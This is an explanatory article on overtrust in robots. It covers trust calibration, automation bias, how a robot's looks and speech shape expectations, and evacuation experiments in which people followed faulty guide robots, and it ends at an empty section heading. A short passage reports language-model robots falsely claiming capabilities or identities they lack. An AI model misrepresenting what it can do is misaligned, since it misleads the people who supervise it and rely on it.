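# Overtrust and miscalibrated reliance on robots, and how a robot's stated limits affect when people intervene

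## Trust, reliance and calibration: what the terms mean

Overtrust in a robot is a person's belief that the robot is more capable than it is. It matters because the mobile robots that make deliveries, guide people and carry things in public buildings sometimes fail, and somebody nearby has to notice and step in. Psychologists and engineers studied the problem in autopilots and process plants long before robots worked in hospitals, and most of the vocabulary comes from that earlier work. One possible remedy is for a robot, or its maker, to state what the robot cannot do. Experiments can test whether people who hear such a statement step in at better moments, but readers need to distinguish a few concepts to understand those experiments.

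A hospital delivery robot, a motorised cabinet that carries blood samples from a ward down to the laboratory, might stop in front of a lift. A nurse sees it, assumes it will get in by itself, and goes back to changing a dressing. The doors open and close, the robot stays where it is, and the samples arrive an hour late.

Trust is the nurse's expectation about the robot, and reliance is her leaving it alone. The robot's actual success rate at boarding lifts depends on neither, and the three can occur in any combination. She might have doubted the robot but left it alone because the patient with the open wound came first. Or she might have expected it to manage but still walked over because the samples were urgent and she was responsible for them.

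The usual definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See's review of research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar systems. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Vulnerability is part of the definition, so if the cabinet held spare linen that nobody wanted until tomorrow, trust would hardly be involved. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, which is trust. That attitude shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and the person acts on the intention if circumstances allow. Robot researchers often ask people only for the belief, such as how likely the robot is to succeed, and report the answer as trust. This looser usage does little harm, and a belief, unlike a feeling, can be compared with a success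 rate.

A supervisor is anyone who can watch a robot and step in, whether a trained operator, a nurse or a householder. An intervention is anything the supervisor does to stop, redirect, correct or take over from the robot. A missed intervention is leaving alone a robot that is going to fail, and a needless intervention is stepping in when the robot would have succeeded on its own.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

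Calibration is the match between how capable a person thinks a robot is and how capable it is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust. They add two other properties, resolution and specificity, because a person who judges a machine correctly overall can still misjudge it in particular cases.

Suppose the cabinet completes 95% of its corridor stretches and 75% of its lift rides, and that 80 of every 100 legs are corridor stretches and 20 are lift rides. In 100 legs, it then fails on four corridor stretches and five lift rides, for an overall success rate of 91%. Three people who watch it might believe the following.

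| | Actual success rate | Day nurse believes | Night nurse believes | Porter believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors (80 legs) | 95% | 91% | 95% | 92% |
| Lifts (20 legs) | 75% | 91% | 75% | 87% |
| All 100 legs | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

The day nurse holds one belief about the robot's success rate, and it equals the true average. But she overrates the robot by 16 points at the lifts and underrates it by four in the corridors. If she can watch only 20 legs in every 100, she has no reason to choose one leg over another, and by chance she will see about two of the nine failures. The night nurse watches the same number of legs, all at the lifts, and sees five. A researcher who compared only overall belief with overall success would judge both nurses perfectly calibrated, so calibration has to mean the match between belief and success in the task and setting at hand.

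Resolution is how closely changes in trust match differences in capability. The porter knows that lifts are worse, but his belief drops by only five points when the robot's performance drops by 20, so his trust has poor resolution. The day nurse's trust has no resolution because it doesn't change with the robot's capability.

Specificity describes what a person's trust applies to. Trust has functional specificity when a person holds separate views of separate functions or modes, as the night nurse does for riding lifts and driving down corridors. It has temporal specificity when the person's view changes as the robot's capability changes between moments or situations. If success at the lifts fell to 50% during visiting hours and the night nurse still believed it was 75%, her trust would have functional specificity but not temporal specificity. People can show functional specificity, at least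 in a simulated plant. Lee and See cite experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. It is less obvious whether people separate a robot's functions as readily when one body performs them all.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two ways in which reliance goes wrong. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. The word implies no ill intent. Disuse is under-reliance, the neglect of automation that would have helped. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is one of Lee and See's examples of misuse. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not step in as the ship drifted off course for a day or more and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers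 and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for cases where designers automate a function, or managers install the automation, without due regard for how this affects the people left in charge.

They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Suppose the cabinet jams on one trip in 100, and an alarm catches nine jams in ten but also goes off on 5% of the trips without a jam. Over 1,000 trips, the alarm sounds for nine real jams and about 50 times when nothing is wrong. Because jams are rare, false alarms far outnumber true ones, even at a 5% error rate that the designer may have thought quite respectable. A nurse who gets up every time will find a jammed robot on roughly one walk in six or seven, and will probably stop getting up.

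Both errors tend to reinforce themselves. A person who stops using a machine no longer sees it work, so she gets no evidence that could restore her trust. Someone who trusts it highly checks it less often, misses the occasional fault, and so trusts it even more. Lee and See give this loop as one reason why two people who start with slightly different attitudes can end up at opposite extremes.

Automation bias is a narrower idea, which *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. A nurse shows this bias by relying on a ward screen that lists the samples as delivered when the cabinet is in plain view by the lift. Overtrust is too high a belief in the system, and automation bias is a failure to use the evidence that would lower that belief. The bias can also lead to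 inaction, as when a supervisor takes the lack of a warning to mean that all is well. Evacuation experiments look for something similar when people follow a guide robot that has already gone wrong.

### What automation leaves people to do

Engineers call the nurse's position supervisory control. The machine steers from moment to moment, while the person sets the task, watches, and takes over when something goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, makes the classic argument that this is a bad job to give anyone.

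Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the system and take over when necessary. Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, but after months of only monitoring, the same operator may make it swing back and forth around the target, as an inexperienced one would. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than average. They also have to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to find this out, but a supervisor who has to act in seconds doesn't have that time. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual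 intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Citing laboratory research on vigilance, she also wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Later experiments cited by Lee and See complicate this. In one, people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost all of its failures, but in others, people with several tasks missed failures in highly reliable automation. The second result also held for experienced pilots and for rare faults. Ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a session substantially improved people's detection of failures afterwards. Ward nurses have patients to look after, so they are clearly in the same situation as the people with several tasks.

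Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to a hospital corridor. Her operators had once run the plant by hand, but a nurse may never have steered the robot, and so would have no manual skill to lose or fall back on. Bainbridge's smaller point about hidden failures applies very well. Automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A robot that keeps moving back and forth in front of a blocked lift looks busy from the far end of a ward, so staff there could miss that it is stuck.

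A missed failure does not prove overtrust. Lee and See mention the view that an operator who seldom checks a reliable machine may be checking it about as often as is sensible, given the effort each check takes. How often an operator should check, and how likely a failure should be before they step in, depends on how serious each kind of error would be.

### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

Most of what researchers know about trust in robots comes from questionnaires. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on whether unsettlingly humanlike agents lose people's trust, counted 46 studies that used self-report alone and seven that also inferred trust from participants' behavior. In another review, *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), about a quarter of the articles on human–robot trust used questions written for that one study,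 which makes their results hard to compare.

The wording of the question matters. The survey in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) told people, for example, that a robot reported a three-in-five chance of moving a drink can into a basket. It then asked separately what success rate the robot had reported, how confident they were that it would succeed, whether they would be comfortable with it doing the task in their home, and whether they trusted it to do the task on its own. Someone can answer the first question correctly and give any answers to the other three. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, used bets for money to measure people's belief that a robot would succeed. Participants watched videos of a robot arm and bet on either the robot or a coin toss. If the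 two bets pay the same, a person who picks the robot thinks its chances are better than even, but the choice doesn't show whether they think those chances are 60% or 95%.

Reliance is different from all of these. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Colleen Patton (2023) pooled correlations between rated trust and reliance from published studies, mostly of automated aids and plant controllers. The weighted average was 0.15, so differences in rated trust account for about 2% of the variation in how much people depend on the automation. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but those extremes came from samples of 18 and six people. In a later version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) add that when experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as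 use did.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) reports a contrary result. In its experiment with an aid that recommended manoeuvres, trust ratings correlated with compliance at 0.59 in one condition and 0.67 in the other. Patton's average also compares different people with one another, and studies that follow the same people over time can give different results. Lee and See cite a time-series model of trust that accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance on a simulated plant. So if one nurse's trust falls, she may well step in more often than before, even if her rating is a poor guide to whether she steps in more often than her colleague.

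The gap between trust and reliance has mostly ordinary causes. People tend to take manual control when they trust themselves more than the machine, even if they also trust the machine. They may leave automation off because engaging it would take more time or effort than it saves. A busy supervisor may rely on a robot she doubts because she has no choice. Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, point out that reliance can be entirely passive, whereas a person has to decide to hand over a task. The nurse who left the robot at the lift, for example, may have relied on it without deciding to.

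Average behaviour can mislead, just as average belief can. Experimenters who study advice often compute its weight as (B − A)/(R − A), where A is a person's first estimate, R is the machine's recommendation and B is the person's revised estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The mean is typically about 0.3. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) explains that this figure fits both someone who always moves three-tenths of the way towards the advice and someone who adopts it outright three times in ten. If people follow the second pattern with a robot, it matters which recommendations they adopt.

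To show that people are miscalibrated, a study has to meet the three conditions that Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) set for their review, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*: the researchers must assess trust, define or vary what the system can do, and compare the two. An experiment showing only that people trust a system more after an explanation doesn't qualify, because it can't establish whether the increase was deserved. Of more than 1,000 papers, 96 qualified, and none reported a field study. Wischnewski and colleagues accept behaviour as a measure of trust, but Patton's figures give some reason not to. For supervisors of robots, it is safer to record belief and action separately in each setting, along with the robot's success rate there.

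A log of interventions from a field study also cannot show which were needless and which were timely. Once a nurse has pushed a robotic cabinet into a lift, for example, nobody learns whether it would have got in without her. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using a scripted robot or a simulation in which they fix the outcome beforehand.

### Whether "trust" is the right word

Some scholars doubt that people trust robots at all. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, draw on sociology to argue that trust between people depends on conditions that a robot cannot meet. Both parties commit themselves, and each can make claims on how the other behaves. The trusted party could betray the other, which is worse than disappointing them. The person who trusts also gives up some of her judgement to the other, whereas someone who merely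 relies on something keeps judging it. By that standard, the nurse only relies on the cabinet, because she keeps the right to overrule it. They suggest that a sociologist could accuse roboticists of a "category error".

They also concede the other side's main point, that people often react to a robot's failure much as they would to a person's, whether or not the robot has intentions. Lee and See describe an experiment in which this similarity was only partial. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was in fact the same controller. Trust fell quickly in both cases when the pump performed badly. But how participants thought others saw them affected only their willingness to hand over to the supposed operator, and trust predicted handovers to the machine better than handovers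 to the supposed operator.

The thin notion, with only an expectation, an act and a success rate, is enough to judge whether a supervisor steps in at the right moment. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, treating trust as something in the person and trustworthiness as a property of the robot. The disagreement matters more when researchers borrow predictions from human relationships. Trust between partners is supposed to begin with predictability, then move to dependability and finally to faith. With automation, the order can reverse. Lee and See report that operators who had read a description of a system's purpose had a high level of trust in that purpose from the start. A nurse who has read the robot's leaflet but never seen it deal with a lift is in much the same position.

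## How people judge what a robot can do before they have seen it work

A nurse who has never watched a delivery robot board a lift will still have some idea of whether it can. The idea may come from the robot's shape, voice or name, from a film the manufacturer showed at a ward meeting, or from her robot vacuum cleaner at home. None of these shows how often the robot succeeds, and most have little to do with lifts.

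*Warning*, a University of Manitoba paper about people who meet robots in places like hospitals and airports, uses the term "expectation discrepancy" for the gap between what people expect of a robot and what it can do. People who notice the gap are disappointed, while those who don't may keep trusting the robot with things it can't do. People can also expect too little. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that a robot may close its eyes while cameras elsewhere on its body keep recording. Someone who interprets the closed eyes as they would a person's will think the robot perceives less than it does.

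### Body and face

Even infants treat face-like shapes and certain kinds of movement as signs of a social agent. Berzuk and colleagues argue that lifelike features then lead people to use what they know about humans or animals to decide how to deal with a robot. People may assume that a robot with eyes can see and understand what is in front of it, as a person with eyes usually can, even if the robot's eyes do nothing except follow a face around the room. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) uses an existing term, the "perceptual belief problem", for the mismatch between what a robot can perceive and what people think it can perceive. This mismatch matters when a supervisor has to guess whether the robot has noticed a trolley parked across the corridor.

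People also act on such guesses. *Does the Appearance of Autonomous Conversational Robots Affect User Spoken Behaviors* (2025) compared how visitors at a real conference talked to ERICA, a very human-like robot, and to TELECO, a less human-like one. Visitors used more complex syntax with ERICA and stumbled over their words more with TELECO. The proposed explanation is that they assumed ERICA could follow complicated sentences. Studying speech has the advantage of not requiring a questionnaire, but grammar is only indirect evidence of what visitors believed. Visitors also had very little to lose if the robot misunderstood them.

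*Humanoid Factors* (2026) notes that people may also under-use robots that look less capable than they are. A hospital robot that looks like a cupboard could well have this problem.

### From talking to doing

Human abilities tend to come together, so it is natural to infer one from another. Someone who can explain the way to the laboratory, for example, can usually also walk there. Cha, Dragan and colleagues proposed in a short early paper that people extend this inference to robots, so that when a robot speaks, they assume it can also do unrelated things that humans do well, such as handling objects.

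In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa tested this online with 186 people. The participants watched videos in which a robot entered a kitchen, took a meal out of a microwave and left, while an actor washed dishes beside it. In half the videos, the robot dropped the meal and did not acknowledge it. The robot was silent, gave warnings ("Be careful, I'm going to move backwards"), made small talk about basketball, or did both. Each person saw two of the eight videos, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed the robot could do each of fourteen jobs, including laundry, lawn work and child care.

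Silent robots averaged 4.35, and robots that spoke averaged 4.74. When participants had to pick the more physically capable of two robots, they chose speaking robots about 60% of the time. Robots that kept hold of the meal averaged 5.30 and those that dropped it averaged 4.04, a difference about three times as large as the one for speech.

Part of the effect of speech may be sensible, because the fourteen "physical" jobs included acting as an alarm system and helping someone get ready, and a robot that talks would probably be better at both. None of the jobs was finding the way around a building, although bringing a drink would involve some navigation. So the study supports the idea that people generally expect more physical skill from a robot that speaks, but it is an extrapolation to say that they expect a fluent robot to navigate well.

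The kind of talk may matter as well. Among robots that succeeded, those that made small talk scored 5.59 and those that gave warnings scored 5.18. Among robots that dropped the meal, the order was reversed, at 3.93 for small talk and 4.14 for warnings. Cha and colleagues found no significant interaction, so the reversal could be chance and is only weak evidence that stating limits helps a robot's score when it fails. Some participants commented that the warnings "revealed its limitations", and others found the small talk at odds with the robot's failure to acknowledge its mistake.

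In *What Am I?*, Ali, Green and Iqbal (2024) varied a robot's fluency and competence separately in an in-person experiment. Sixty adults played three rounds of a guessing game with NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot described an animal, and the person identified it using a list of animals and their characteristics. When the person answered correctly, the competent robot confirmed the answer, while the incompetent one rejected it and named the wrong animal. The robot spoke correct English to half the participants and made grammatical errors such as "What I am?" with the other half. All participants then rated the robot's reliability from 1 to 5.

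| | Right about the animal | Wrong about the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grammar | 3.87 | 3.20 |
| Faulty grammar | 3.73 | 1.73 |

Grammar made almost no difference to the robot's reliability ratings when it was right, but good grammar raised them by about a point and a half when it was wrong. Intelligence ratings followed a similar pattern, though grammar mattered more there even when the robot was right. Fluency seems to have reduced the effect of mistakes on the robot's ratings, which is worrying if a supervisor is supposed to learn from those mistakes. But each group had only about 15 people, and Ali and colleagues compared the four groups without directly testing whether grammar mattered more when the robot was wrong. The only significant differences in reliability ratings were between the robot that was wrong and had bad grammar and each of the other three. The game was also entirely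 verbal, so it can't show that people infer a physical skill from a verbal one.

*Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025) found that people tended to rate a hesitant voice agent, with no robot body, as more competent and dependable than a fluent one. This appears to conflict with the result from Ali and colleagues, but both can be right. Ali and colleagues used grammatical errors and deliberately avoided hesitation, which participants might have taken for a malfunction or for the robot's natural behaviour. Unlike a grammatical error, which is a failure, an "um" may suggest that the agent is working on a hard problem. An engineer who adds hesitations to make a robot seem less sure of itself could therefore make people trust it more.

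### Robots that speak through language models

Fluent speech used to be hard to build, so it might have been evidence of a robot's other abilities. Suppose half of all hospital robots can board a lift unaided. If 60% of those robots speak fluently and only 20% of the others do, a fluent robot has a 75% chance of being able to board a lift. Now suppose manufacturers all buy the same language model, and 90% of both groups speak fluently. A fluent robot's chance is then 50%, the same as the average for all hospital robots, so its fluency is no longer evidence that it can board a lift.

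Engineers can add conversation to a robot separately from its other abilities. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran the language software for Misty II, a small mobile robot, on an external device, while the robot itself captured sound, spoke and moved. Participants in their pilot study worked with the robot on two puzzles. One version offered encouragement and help when the software inferred that a person was frustrated or stuck, and the other kept to brief answers and check-ins. Participants trusted the responsive version more afterwards, but the version made no reliable difference to how accurately they solved the puzzles. In the second puzzle, the robot had no access to the clues and could give only general advice about reasoning.

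Trust that rises without any gain in accuracy isn't necessarily miscalibrated, because encouragement can be useful to someone who is stuck. The sample was also small, and dropouts and scheduling partly determined which robot each participant got. Heron and Lau found that the advantage in trust shrank as spoken communication broke down, so people may partly revise their impression of a well-spoken robot when it fails to understand them.

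*Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) comes closer to showing that people infer one ability from another. People who talked to a robot with a language model expected its gestures, gaze and facial expressions to be as sophisticated as its language, while users of text and voice agents did not look for such cues. The paper attributes this to the robot's language more than to its body. But the text and voice agents had no body, so comparing them with the robot can't separate the two influences very well. A better test would add a second robot with the same body and poorer speech.

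The language model can also make false statements about the robot. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of small talk with a robot during shared work, one participant asked the robot whether it was the one they saw when walking past another building. It answered, "Yes, that's likely me." Another participant described an answer about lost holiday photographs as empathetic and "really intelligent". *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) treats language models' claims to capabilities they lack as a form of hallucination, meaning fluent but false output, though it covers language models in general, not robots.

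Robot designers have done little to prevent this. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (2026) reviewed the prompts, or written instructions, that researchers give to the language models in their robots. About half included some way of handling expectations or failures, but none described the robot's body or the limits of what it could sense, reach or know. If a nurse asks such a robot to take a sample to the laboratory, nothing in the prompt would lead the model to answer that the robot can't use the lift.

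### Names, job titles and manner

A job title might lead people to expect the abilities that go with the role, so that they expect a "guide" to know the building and a "nursing assistant" to know when a patient needs help. The prompts in that review mostly established an identity for the robot, so a robot can easily have a name and a role without any stated limits.

There is little experimental evidence on this, and the closest test varied the robot's manner, not its title. In *Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human Robot Cooperation*, Goetz, Kiesler and Powers (2003) had a robot lead people through exercises in either a serious or a playful way. People then exercised for an average of 53 seconds after the serious robot and 25 seconds after the playful one, and they rated the serious robot as smarter. The robot's manner affected behaviour, but exercising for about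 half a minute longer doesn't require much belief in the robot's competence.

People may also name a robot because they already trust it. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, mention a bomb-disposal unit that called its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts for its performance, all after seeing it work. If a survey found that people trust robots with names more, researchers would have to rule out that the trust came first before concluding that names increase trust.

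### Demonstrations and promises

A promotional video shows a selected success. Suppose a robot gets into a lift on half its attempts. If a crew films four attempts, there is a 94% chance of at least one good take. For a robot that succeeds nine times in ten, the chance is over 99.9%. Both robots are therefore almost equally likely to produce a successful video, and a viewer who treats it as a typical attempt will infer too much about the robot's reliability.

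The successful kitchen videos in *Perceived Robot Capability* are a fair stand-in for this kind of film. Cha and colleagues used recordings instead of live sessions partly because the robot could not do the task reliably. People who saw it fetch a meal gave it higher average ratings across jobs as different as laundry and pet care than people who saw it drop the meal. Because everyone saw a video, the study can't show how much the success raised expectations and how much the dropped meal lowered them.

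A maker could instead publish counts of how often a robot succeeds. The survey in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* gave people the robot's estimate for the task they had asked for, with the drink can, and its results on a related task. They read that it had moved an aubergine from a sink to a pot in seven out of ten attempts, and that it had failed by hitting the sink. Such counts avoid relying on a selected example, but the reader still has to decide how much an aubergine resembles a can.

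What people hear about a robot beforehand can change how they judge its performance. Paepcke and Takayama (2010), in *Judging a bot by its cover*, gave 24 people either high or low expectations of a robot pet, which was either Pleo, a toy dinosaur, or AIBO, a robot dog, with about six people in each combination. People with low expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot's competence more highly, although one might expect high expectations to produce high ratings by leading people to look for competence.

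People probably judged the robot against what they had been told to expect. If so, a modest introduction could leave someone with a higher opinion of the robot after using it than a boastful one would. That opinion may not be more accurate, and the experiment, unlike later work on briefing drivers, did not test whether people supervised the robot better. It involved only 24 people and two toys, so it justifies little more than testing low expectations in a hospital. Dennler, Ruan and colleagues also warn in *MUFaSAA Dataset* that people will expect a robot to be useless if a designer sets expectations too low.

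### Other machines, and other people

Most people have little experience of robots. Participants in the speech study rated their previous interaction with robots at 1.66 out of 7, and Cha and colleagues suppose that science fiction and popular culture fill the gap. This may be changing, as more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have worked in private homes, according to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026). Someone whose Roomba often gets stuck under the sofa might expect a hospital robot to get stuck too, perhaps wrongly.

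People can decide against using a robot because of its reputation, before anyone switches it on. Hancock and colleagues describe military robots that operators never took "out of the box", often because the robots had a bad reputation or looked complicated. These accounts are anecdotal, and it is hard to find controlled evidence on how experience with one machine affects beliefs about a different robot.

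People may also use a human as the standard. In a smaller study by Cha and colleagues, with 20 participants, the robot fetched the meal in either 2.3 minutes or half that time. The faster speed was well beyond what robots could then achieve, but ratings of the robot's physical capability were only about a third of a point higher. Some participants said it was "still not fast enough", and others saw no reason speed would help with other jobs. The effect was about the same size as that of speech, which added 0.39 points. Cha and colleagues contrast the two results, but the main difference is that the speech study had many more participants.

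### How much performance, appearance and the person count

The 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues is the usual source for the claim that a robot's performance affects trust more than its looks. They pooled ten studies that reported correlations with trust (r, which runs from −1 to 1) and eleven that compared experimental groups (d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations).

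| Influence on trust | Correlation r (studies) | Experimental effect d (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| The person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| The environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |

Converting d into r with the formula r = d/√(d² + 4), which assumes two groups of equal size, makes the columns comparable. For performance, r is 0.33, almost the same as the correlation in the first column. For attributes, r is 0.23, far above the first column's 0.03, possibly because experimenters pick robots that differ sharply, while the robots in a correlational study may differ only a little. Neither figure for attributes measures appearance alone, because "attributes" also included the robot's personality and how close it was, among other things.

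The evidence on human characteristics is weaker still. The two experiments found effects of 0.01 and −0.88, and two results are hardly enough for an average. Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that human characteristics don't matter. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, their 2021 update, kept the same broad division into human, robot and context, and identified significant influences on trust in each. The earlier near-zero result for human characteristics therefore probably reflected a shortage of studies.

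Nearly all the trust scores in the 2011 analysis came from a questionnaire that people answered once, after an interaction, when many of them had seen some of the robot's performance. A nurse meeting a robot for the first time has not, so the large figure for performance doesn't mean that the robot's looks have little influence on her first guess about what it can do.

### Does human-like design cause overtrust?

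*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots with language models, lists human-likeness among the factors that make people more willing to trust a robot. Most evidence for such claims shows that people trust one design more than another, but not whether the extra trust is misplaced.

The kitchen videos come closest to showing overtrust. The silent robot and the talking robot had the same physical abilities, so their different average ratings can't both have been right. The robot also couldn't fetch a meal dependably enough for a live study, yet people's average rating of the silent robot across the fourteen jobs was above the midpoint of the scale. They seem to have overrated it even without speech, and speech raised the rating a little more. The evidence would be stronger if people had estimated a success rate, because an average rating of 4.35 across laundry and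 thirteen other jobs doesn't correspond to an exact level of ability.

There is less evidence about behaviour. The most direct comes from simulated emergencies, where people were more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones, according to UC Merced's *How I AI*. The serious exercise robot also changed what people did, but through its manner rather than its shape, and ERICA changed only how they spoke. A mistake by either robot would have had little consequence for the person, so trust in Lee and See's sense was barely involved.

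A robot's attributes had almost no correlation with trust in the 2011 meta-analysis, and neither grammar nor correct answers significantly changed whether people would work with the NAO robot again. Ali and colleagues suggest that the second result was due to the game's low stakes. If they are right, people on a hospital ward might stop working with a fluent but error-prone robot sooner, because a wrong answer there could delay a patient's results.

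## Over-reliance: following a robot that has already failed

Because a wrong answer in a guessing game has no consequences for the player, some researchers have staged emergencies to test whether people keep relying on a faulty robot when they have something to lose. A robot makes mistakes while guiding someone through a building, an alarm goes off, and the robot then offers to lead the way out. In the two experiments most relevant to this question, most people followed the robot.

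Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) point out in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that an evacuee, unlike an operator, can't take control of the robot. She has to choose between its directions and her own judgement. A visitor following a guide robot through a hospital faces the same choice, whereas a nurse can push a delivery cabinet into the lift by hand.

### The staged fire at Georgia Tech

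The best-known of these experiments is reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the study's real purpose. The researchers asked each volunteer to follow a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side to a conference room, where the volunteer filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot.

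In the main experiment, the robot went straight to the conference room for half of the 26 volunteers. For the other half, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had red lights on and was pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs. All 26 went where the robot pointed.

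The researchers had expected people who saw the robot get lost to ignore it, because a single failure had sharply reduced trust in online simulations such as those in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015).

The other 16 volunteers took part in small follow-up studies of different failures. For several, the robot stopped moving before the emergency and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another version, the robot made its mistake during the fire by pointing to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit. Even then, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

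Wagner, Robinette and Howard later reported that all 13 people whose robot had not failed followed it, and that 27 of the 29 whose robot had failed "followed or stood by" it. Subtracting the main experiment's figures from these totals gives the follow-up studies' results.

| What the robot had done | Volunteers | Followed or stood by it |
|---|---|---|
| Guided well | 13 | 13 |
| Got lost on the way to the conference room | 13 | 13 |
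| Failed in one of the follow-up studies | 16 | 14 |

The last row overstates how many people obeyed the robot, because it includes those who just stood beside it in the smoky hallway. In a real fire, though, standing still could be as dangerous as going into the dark room.

The result in the second row comes from only 13 people. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about 5% of the time. Nobody refused in either half of the main experiment, so the experiment can't show whether the robot's earlier mistake made people slightly less willing to follow.

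The experiment also had no group that faced the smoke without a robot. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that people in emergencies sometimes ignore nearby exits and head for the entrance they know. The robot therefore likely changed where many volunteers went, but the experiment doesn't measure how many.

### Virtual fires and shootings at UC Merced

A convincing emergency is hard to stage. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, explains that participants know they are in an experiment, that they could hurt themselves if they panicked, and that news of a fake fire spreads quickly on a campus. Researchers at Penn State and UC Merced therefore used virtual reality, as Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) describe in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*.

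Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, describe the procedure for a simulated shooting. A participant meets a physical robot in the laboratory, then puts on a headset that shows her a copy of the room with the robot in the same place. She sits in a swivel chair and walks by sliding her feet. The researchers tell her they want feedback on possible new campus buildings, and the robot gives her a tour of the first one. It reminds her that she can go anywhere and handle anything she finds, then follows her for two minutes while she explores. Later it tells her she can leave a building by any exit she sees.

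In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. Then the participant hears gunshots and screams and sees a simulated bystander shot dead, and a window shatters beside her. She could hide behind a large whiteboard or leave through nearby exits that other characters are using. The robot asks her to follow it and eventually heads for a distant exit near the gunman. In a comparison condition, it announces an emergency and powers down.

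The team published its results in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* in late 2026. 홍 (2026) reports in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, an article for the Korean news site Insight, that about 300 students took part in either a simulated shooting or a simulated fire. In the fire, a device around the neck gave off a smell of smoke and a heater provided warmth. The robot went the wrong way twice and admitted it. When it then told people to follow, 59% went past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or gunfire (69% with a humanoid robot and 49% with a plain one). When the robot shut down instead, everyone fled or hid.

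This experiment fills two gaps in the Georgia Tech study. The shutdown condition shows what people do without a guide, so the robot's request must account for most or all of the 59%. This robot also led people towards danger. The exit at the back of the Georgia Tech building was a real way out, so using it would not have hurt the 26 volunteers who did, even if they trusted the robot for bad reasons.

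The difference between the two robots is large, but the estimate is imprecise. If each robot guided about 100 students, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 to 33 percentage points. A human-like design may have the opposite effect over a longer interaction. In a study that George Mason University describes, people were more engaged by an expressive robot than by a motionless one, but their trust fell faster when the expressive robot began behaving badly. In the UC Merced study, people had only a few minutes between the robot's mistakes and the emergency, and they had to decide quickly.

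### The robot at the dormitory door

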